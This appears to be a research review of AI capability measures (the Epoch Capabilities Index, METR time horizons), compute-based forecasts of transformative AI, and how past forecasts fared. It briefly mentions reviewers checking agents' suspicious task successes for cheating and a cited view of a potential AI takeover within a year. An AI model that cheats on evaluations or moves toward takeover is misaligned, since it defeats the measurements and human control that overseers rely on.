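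On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The formula predicts that GPT-4 will score 83% on WinoGrande and GPT-5 will score 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it predicts 3% for GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-5. The same gap in capability can look small or large depending on the test, which is the main reason to prefer the combined scale to any single score.

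The most capable models improved roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues gave the statistical model no information about dates or compute, so they didn't build in the steady rise. The published ECI uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

A single number for capability hides differences in what models do well. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The index also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models had yet scored well on them. The size of a unit on the index depends on the assumed S-curve, so equal yearly gains needn't mean equal gains in usefulness.

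### Measuring tasks in human time

Most people find "a task that takes a skilled person two hours" easier to grasp than a capability of 2.65. This is the appeal of the time horizon, the measure used by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, but METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings. Each AI model attempts every task six times, with software that lets it use tools. A program scores the results, and human reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

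METR fits an S-curve to the model's successes and failures. In symbols, the predicted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

P = σ(k × (ln h − ln t))

where *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. Using logarithms means that the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points give the curve a *k* of about 0.58, meaning that the odds of success fell by a third each time the task length doubled. Extending the curve to 99% reliability would give a horizon of about seven seconds, but that figure is unreliable because METR has too few very short tasks to check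 it. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability, which he considers the central weakness of such systems.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would often need much less time, so METR compares the model with a new hire or an outside contractor.

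To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If the model solves most of the longest ones, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies at or beyond the edge of the data, and its estimated position depends on a few results. In January METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it had human timings for only five of the 31. Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following month, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

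Longer tasks would help, but as Lee points out, a single human attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to try one.

The estimated growth rate is more robust than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that scales all horizons equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR gave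 its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

The choice of tasks matters more. For models released since 2023, METR's older task suite gave a doubling time of 165 days and the January suite gave 131 days, mainly because the January suite lowered the estimates for early models and raised those for recent ones.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes an S-curve in the logarithm of task length, a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the exponential trend. This is a fair warning about the longest tasks, where one success can add hours to the estimate. But the curve doesn't determine when such a model appears. If developers had taken three years to produce each improvement instead of a few months, the same method would have shown a much flatter trend.

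### METR's update of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, METR's task suite had too few long tasks and resembled ordinary work too little. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* had criticised METR for relying on automatically scored tasks in which agents rarely had to cooperate, economise on resources or face lasting consequences for mistakes, and for timing a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR had itself listed most of these differences from real work, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

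In November METR published new results that dealt with both problems by adding tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended and relevant to AI research. On the harder tasks with checkable answers, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had attempted them.

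Results were weaker where success required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Kinniment and colleagues, models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but no one can yet express that improvement as a doubling time comparable with the one for software.

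A likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that pass a check. They can run millions of checks on programs and proofs, but not on the choice of a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the recent acceleration in benchmark scores is concentrated in programming and mathematics. The 27-hour figure may also not apply to office work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

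In March 2025 METR had reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate they grow 3.3-fold in a year, compared with tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the first report, at 56 minutes. At the seven-month pace, the best models would have reached just under seven hours twenty months later. They actually reached 27 hours, which is nearly five doublings, or one about every four months. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between.

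The faster pace predates 2026. For models released since 2024, METR's original tasks had already implied a doubling time of 109 days (3.6 months), and its January suite implied 89 days. The November results make the faster trend more credible because it now extends to tasks hard enough to test the newest models, but they don't show that progress sped up again during the year.

### What the link with compute can show about cause

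The best evidence that compute causes improvement comes from scaling experiments. Researchers increase the size of the model and the amount of text while keeping the training method the same, and the error falls. Nobody has run a comparable experiment for the ECI or the time horizon at the frontier. Each point on those graphs is a commercial product with its own methods, data and tools, and the later products benefited from better methods as well as more compute. Compute has grown and methods have improved steadily for years, so capability would correlate with compute even if better methods had caused most of the gains.

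Training compute alone does not explain the capability scores in Ho and colleagues' data. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from 2024, scores 1.66, slightly above the original GPT-4. o1-mini, an early reasoning model that OpenAI offered as a smaller alternative to o1, scores 2.16 at its high setting. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, even though it had one of the largest training runs of its time. Methods and the compute used when answering must account for part of these results.

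The software around a model also affects how well it performs. When METR moved the same tasks from its own testing system to another, GPT-4o's measured horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes, with no change to either model. Some of that difference is noise, but METR found that both models did significantly better in the old system. Marcus credits much of the progress of early 2026 to code interpreters, verification and other tools. The horizon graph can't test this claim because it measures a model and its tools together.

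Compute and time horizons also no longer grow at the same rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, notes that both had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, which would be consistent with compute driving progress. From 2024 horizons grew about tenfold a year, without a similar acceleration in compute. The essay favors the explanation that developers had begun to scale up reinforcement learning from a very small base, so they could increase it many times over at little cost. Another possibility is that models were using more compute to answer each question. Under either explanation, the faster growth should end once these uses take up a large share of the budget, and *METR Time Horizons* expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows little sign of one, though a trend fitted over several years would be slow to reveal it.

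Comparing compute with capability can also be circular. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of some models from their benchmark scores, where the developers disclose little. Plotting those estimates against the ECI would show a strong correlation, partly because the estimates were made by assuming one.

Evidence from inside a developer can better separate the causes of faster progress. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the speed-up and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic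 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check that reasoning. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Even if METR is right, its finding concerns only the change in the speed of progress. Anthropic's compute grew rapidly before and during the acceleration, and may have caused much of the progress in both periods. To learn how much, researchers would need to see what happens when compute stops growing while work on better methods continues. No leading developer has yet stopped adding compute.

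## From compute trends to dates

To turn a compute trend into a timeline, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much effective compute a milestone would require and a projection of when some developer could afford that much. Nobody knows the requirement, so forecasters express it as a probability distribution. The chance of reaching the milestone by a given year is then the chance that the requirement is no larger than the compute available that year:

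P(milestone by year Y) = P(requirement ≤ effective compute available in year Y)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the requirement is below 10²⁷ FLOP, 30% that it is below 10²⁹ and 60% that it is below 10³², and expects developers to reach these amounts in 2027, 2029 and 2033. The resulting timeline is 10% by 2027, 30% by 2029 and 60% by 2033. The other 40% covers larger requirements and the possibility that no amount of compute would be enough with anything like current methods.

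Such a model estimates when a large enough training run will become affordable. That date is the arrival date of transformative AI only if someone promptly pays for the run and knows how to do everything else required.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. To make "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" testable, Cotra defined transformative AI in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

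Since no one had built such a system, Cotra looked for guidance in biology, which has produced the only general intelligence we know of. She considered six amounts of computation that might indicate the requirement. Epoch AI describes these "anchors" as follows:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor is the computation performed over the whole of evolution since the first neurons.
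- Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and use scaling laws to estimate how much training it would need. They differ in how long each lesson takes.
- The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, again with long lessons.

Joseph Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that gives a lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Cotra therefore had to assign less probability to compute requirements that developers had already met without producing anything transformative.

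For the neural network anchors, the calculation is:

training compute = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term is the effective horizon, which is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. This is immediate when the model predicts the next word, but may take months when it runs a research project. For example, if a model runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and trains on 20 trillion data points, training requires 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with a horizon of one second, 1.7 × 10³³ with a horizon of one day, and 6 × 10³⁵ with a horizon of one year. Much of the disagreement about the compute requirement is about whether a model can learn to do long tasks by training on short ones.

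Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined weight of 65% and reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The combined distribution gave non-negligible probability to requirements anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, assuming 2020 methods.

Cotra projected three supply-side quantities, each growing exponentially and then levelling off, and *Transformative AI and Compute* gives her figures. FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years until it has grown by six orders of magnitude, around 2100. Algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit of one to five orders of magnitude. Spending on one training run starts at about $1 million, the estimated cost of the most expensive published run at the time, and can rise to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a share based on the Apollo programme. For the United States, that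 would have been about $200 billion in 2020.

Together, these ceilings limit effective compute to about 12 to 17 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's level, so requirements above about 10⁴⁰ FLOP cannot be met this century. The median estimate for when a transformative training run becomes affordable was about 2052.

Cotra said she had thought much less about the supply side than about the anchors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model's most serious error was its assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

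Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). The main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a greater chance that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress in the field. The first two lowered the estimated compute requirement and did not depend on how fast compute was growing. In the illustration above, replacing a one-day horizon with a one-second horizon reduces the requirement by nearly five orders of magnitude.

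Better scaling laws did not settle the matter either. Cotra's report assumed that a model ten times larger needs about 6.3 times as much data, but Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 results implied ten times as much. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader took this to mean that data might run short. Another was more optimistic, arguing that a brain may be larger than it would need to be if it had more data, because it can't extend its lifespan to collect more experience. A much smaller model trained on more data might therefore match it.

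### How far a date moves when an input changes

The arithmetic that links a requirement to a date is simple enough to do by hand. If a developer starts with C FLOP, needs R, and multiplies its effective compute by g every year, the wait in years is:

t = log(R/C) / log(g)

C is the compute of the largest known training run, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compute for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and Astral Codex Ten cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic progress contributes another factor of three. Together, these rates would make effective compute grow about 15-fold a year. The table shows how long it would take to reach each requirement at that rate, at half the growth in compute, and with no algorithmic progress. The requirements are illustrative, because nobody has established that any of them corresponds to transformative AI. They are measured in compute used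 with today's methods.

| Requirement | Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | Compute 2.5×, algorithms 3× | Compute 5×, no algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2.8 years | 3.8 years | 4.7 years |
| 10³³ FLOP | 5.4 years | 7.2 years | 9.0 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 7.9 years | 10.6 years | 13.3 years |

The projected date depends most on the compute requirement. At 15-fold annual growth, each extra order of magnitude adds about ten months, so forecasters whose requirements differ by three orders of magnitude will disagree by about two and a half years, and those whose requirements differ by 20 will disagree by 17 years. Halving the annual growth factor for compute delays the 10³⁰ date by one year and the 10³³ date by just under two. Halving the factor for algorithms, from 3 to 1.5, has the same effect, because the formula uses only the product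 of the two.

An error in the starting point changes the dates least. If Grok 4 took a third as much compute as estimated, every date in the first column becomes five months later. If some developer has secretly trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, every date becomes ten months earlier.

The lower rows also depend on a large increase in computing hardware. To reach an effective 10³³ FLOP in 5.4 years, a developer would need a run of nearly 3 × 10³⁰ actual FLOP, with better methods supplying the remaining factor of about 360. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could together perform less than a tenth of that run in a year. The growth rates of the past few years are a less reliable guide for requirements that are further away.

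### The objection to a very wide requirement

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* praises the report as the most useful one available, but argues that the model may not have taught us much if the compute requirement matters most and Cotra's distribution for it covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. Its author believed before 2020 that advanced AI was "very roughly 10 to 100 years away", and still believed this after reading the report.

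According to the comment, Cotra also used single best guesses for hardware, algorithms and spending, which left out the uncertainty about them and made the final timeline too narrow. The hardware projection was also too optimistic, because the price of computing had recently been halving roughly every three and a half years, not every two and a half. Over 50 years, the slower rate gives a gain of about 20,000-fold instead of a million-fold. Making both corrections widens the timeline and moves its middle later.

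A reader replied that widening a distribution thickens both of its tails. If hardware, algorithms and spending are more uncertain than Cotra assumed, the reader argued, all three might also go faster than expected, which should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. The reader also suspected that specialised chips would make the price of computing fall faster for AI than in general, at least for some years.

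The strength of the reply can be roughly estimated by spreading the probability for the compute requirement evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms. After six years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, one FLOP achieves as much as about 730 did in 2020, so Grok 4's training run counts as roughly 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If that run was not enough, about 20 orders of magnitude of the range remain. Five more years of 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress, would cover nearly six of them, giving a 29% chance of reaching the requirement. If physical compute grew only 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress continued at the same rate, the chance would be 21%. A sceptic who kept half the probability for the case in which no amount of compute is enough would still get 14% or 11%.

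These numbers depend on the even spread, which is arbitrary. But they show that even someone who knows almost nothing about the requirement has to take the chance of transformative AI in the next five years seriously, because compute is moving through the range so fast. Someone who thinks that chance is close to zero needs a positive reason, such as evidence that the requirement lies near the top of the range or that training compute is the wrong quantity to count. The objection does succeed against treating the 2052 median as a finding, since a modest change in the weights of the anchors would have moved it by a decade, as Cotra's own revision soon did.

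### Other ways to set the requirement

Later models mostly kept the structure and looked for a less speculative requirement than a brain or a genome.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, starts from the scaling law for prediction error. The part of the error that more training could remove measures the gap between a model's predictions and the true statistics of human text. This gap is also about how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell whether the model or a person wrote the text. If the judge would still be unsure after reading a whole report, the model can presumably do the work of the person who writes such reports. The resulting compute estimate is meant as an upper bound, because a model might do the job well without writing like a human.

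The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted allow a rough calculation. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the removable error is 0.063 per token. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 4.6 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 100), which an ideal judge would collect in 73 tokens, or a few sentences. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, the error would have to be about 137 times smaller, which would take around 10³⁸ FLOP under the scaling law. Real readers are much less perceptive than an ideal judge. If they need 100 times as much text to reach the same confidence, the compute requirement falls to about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, barely more than Grok 4's training used. The method replaces the comparison between a model and a brain with a question that researchers could in principle answer through experiments on readers, but the requirement still varies by more than 11 orders of magnitude depending on the answer.

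Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, also from 2023, put the probability of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%. It counted compute instead of data because, when a developer divides a larger budget well, data needs to grow only about as fast as the square root of compute, so compute should run short first.

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model changed the supply side by letting AI speed up the growth of effective compute, which Cotra had treated as unaffected by AI. In Davidson's model, AI gradually takes over economic and research tasks. Systems that can do some of the research speed up the improvement of chips and methods, and their commercial success attracts more spending. Effective compute therefore starts to grow faster before developers reach the full requirement, and the last orders of magnitude take less time than the earlier ones. According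 to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Davidson was mainly interested in the takeoff, the period between AI that could automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, replaced the biological anchors with a measurement of what AI can do. Its *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning a system that does the work of a company's best engineer in a thirtieth of the time. One of its methods is to estimate the time horizon such a system would need and then extend the trend to see when AI will reach it. At METR's latest figures, a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in under ten months and one working year (2,000 hours) in about 22.

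No one knows which of these is the right threshold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) calls this a huge weakness and doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon should grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can change the date a great deal.

The August update therefore relies most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the current uplift were only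 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, it would arrive in spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of five, which would move the original date to November 2027. The employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would distort the doubling time only if their bias had grown.

Effective compute is still the common scale in the full model. Each method estimates the effective compute at which an automated coder appears, and a simulation then projects when developers will reach that level, given their chips, their researchers and the help they get from AI. The model converts effective compute into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, starting from 161 points and a current growth rate of 15 points a year.

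Effective compute depends on the choice of test, which is a difficulty for every model in this family. Saying that methods have become three times more efficient requires a test on which an old AI model and a new one count as equally capable. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds that the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

### Dates on offer in late 2026

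On November 5, 2026, METR published its study of the speed-up at Anthropic, and several forecasters then revised their dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did so for the AI Futures Project on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. thezvi replied in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreeing with the direction of the change but thinking some people were taking it too far.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind in a November 13 essay. Buntz quotes the essay in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, as does The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, gave his numbers in a debate that Patel published on November 27. The last row of the table refers back to the Forecasting Research Institute's spring panel.

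| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
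| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, as the result of an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Expert panel | AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute words it | Median of 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

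Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and full automation in 2040 can both be right, but forecasters do disagree about how soon AI will outperform every expert. Erdil gives this a lower probability than Lifland or any of his colleagues, even though he allows a year longer. However, his figure covers only the route through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, but a takeover is a different kind of event, so his forecast can't be used to date AGI.

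The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines abruptly between August and November 2026. In its first-quarter update, it had already moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was around 2030. By November, all the forecasters in the group thought 2027 likely. They attribute the change above all to METR's study, from which they infer that AI itself is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

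Lifland and colleagues then projected the new evidence forward in several ways, some of them simple extrapolations. If research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, keeps improving at its recent rate, a superhuman AI researcher arrives between July and September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating from employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

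They also reran the full model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The median date in those futures was February 2027. This estimate deserves less weight than the others because it comes from a small, unusual subset of simulations from a model that had just failed a test, and the group has only preliminary ideas about why it failed. The agreement among the simpler methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on evidence from a single company.

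Compute plays only a small part in this revision. The group changed its dates because of evidence about how much AI contributes to research, so someone tracking only chips and training runs would have had no reason to change theirs that week. Patel had different reasons. Earlier in the year, Patel had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and a major reason for revising that estimate was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

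Naam rejects the evidence behind the shortest timelines. He argues that forecasters have extrapolated from benchmarks that a machine can score, while the data OpenAI and Google have released about their own work show AI completing much shorter tasks. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's graph predicted. These data cover only four months at one company, and the tasks employees choose to hand over may not show the most a model can do. Even so, this is the kind of evidence that forecasts based on benchmarks most need to explain. It bears on models that set their requirement by time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it doesn't settle whether compute will keep growing.

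Better data would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They also found that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models had all moved towards earlier dates, and treated this agreement as a stronger signal than any single method. The agreement is some evidence, but survey respondents, traders and modellers all follow the same benchmark results, and often one another, so a single piece of misleading news could move all three. The methods can also still give very different dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a combination of two markets that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030, and one survey median some 17 years later.

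The most serious gap that Sarma and colleagues identify is the lack of resolved forecasts. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" a thousand times can check whether it rained on about 700 of those days. No forecast of when transformative AI will arrive has been settled yet, so nobody can check whether the events a timeline forecaster rates at 50% happen about half the time. Independent researchers have also seldom tested the influential models. Sarma and colleagues want people independent of the companies whose future is in question to test the central assumptions and publish how much the results change, as happens with climate and economic models.

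They also criticise forecasts for seldom showing how a decision would change the outcome. The AI Futures Project has partly dealt with this. Since August, its dates have been for when milestones would arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. A ministry considering such a slowdown can use those dates as its estimate of what happens if nobody acts, but they are not the project's prediction of when the milestones will arrive.

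## How earlier forecasts compared with what happened

Many people who follow AI believe that it keeps advancing faster than expected. If they are right, a planner should treat every current timeline as probably too long and shorten it. Testing this belief requires forecasts recorded in advance, on questions with clear answers. Most such forecasts that have come due concern benchmark scores.

### Predicting benchmark scores

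In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU is the multiple-choice test on which leading models have since reached the ceiling. The other two tested whether AI could classify pictures subtly altered to mislead it and recognise actions in short videos.

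When the forecasts were made, the best system solved about 7% of the MATH problems. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure astonishing and wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. At the end of June 2022, less than a year after the forecasts, Google announced a model that scored 50.3%, a level the forecasters had expected to take almost four years to reach.

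Forecasters expected a score of 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022, and the best model scored 67.5%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the forecasters had given such high scores very little chance. AI also beat the forecast on video recognition, but it fell short of the expected 70.4% on the altered pictures.

The contest had weaknesses. About 60 to 70 people competed for $5,000 per benchmark, which may not have been enough to motivate much effort, and the forecasting platform limited how much uncertainty they could express. One forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside the forecaster's 90% interval. The MATH result would very likely still have been above the 95th percentile.

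Steinhardt then made his own predictions, published in mid-2022, for the following summer. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. Two results can't establish much, but they suggest that a specialist who has just been surprised can forecast well a year ahead.

Forecasts over two or three years went worse. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks* describes both groups as having distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future. Most of the tournament took place after Google's MATH result, so participants could have known of at least one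 large surprise. The 169 participants answered 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
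| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all four scores together, so someone who underestimated those models would have missed all four questions. The table therefore shows something closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities gives odds of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but those figures would be valid only if the four events were independent.

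The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the experts had expected 0.60 million. So participants did not generally underestimate technological progress. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in all three areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture.

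Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts did much better than the typical individual but showed no advantage over extending the trend. This is encouraging for forecasting AI from compute trends, though the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

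The Forecasting Research Institute found essentially no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Relying on the most accurate forecasters would therefore not have favored higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The 13-year shift between the last two surveys happened in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Over the same period, the corresponding date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

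Nobody can check these dates yet. The revision shows that respondents held their earlier answer loosely, though it doesn't prove that answer was wrong. ChatGPT's release gave little evidence about the economy in 2060, so researchers with firm reasons for that date would hardly have moved it so far in response.

The 2016 respondents also made forecasts for narrower tasks, such as expecting AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026. Chatbots were doing so by 2023, so the respondents had again underestimated the pace of progress. How far off they were depends on how good the essay has to be, and survey milestones are often ambiguous in this way. The next forecast to check is from the 2023 survey, whose respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, that won't show whether the forecast was right, because they gave that outcome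 a 90% chance.

### Whether progress itself sped up

A forecast can fail because the forecaster misreads a steady trend, or because the trend changes. In April 2026 Epoch AI published *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which tries to find out whether the trend had changed. It uses four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual problems. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight possible curves:

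| Curve | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|
| Linear | The pace stays the same |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models follow one straight line and other models another |
| Piecewise linear | The pace may change once, at whatever date fits best |
| Log-augmented linear | The pace keeps rising, but by less and less |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The pace rises as a power of the time elapsed |
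| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | The pace rises without limit as a certain date approaches |

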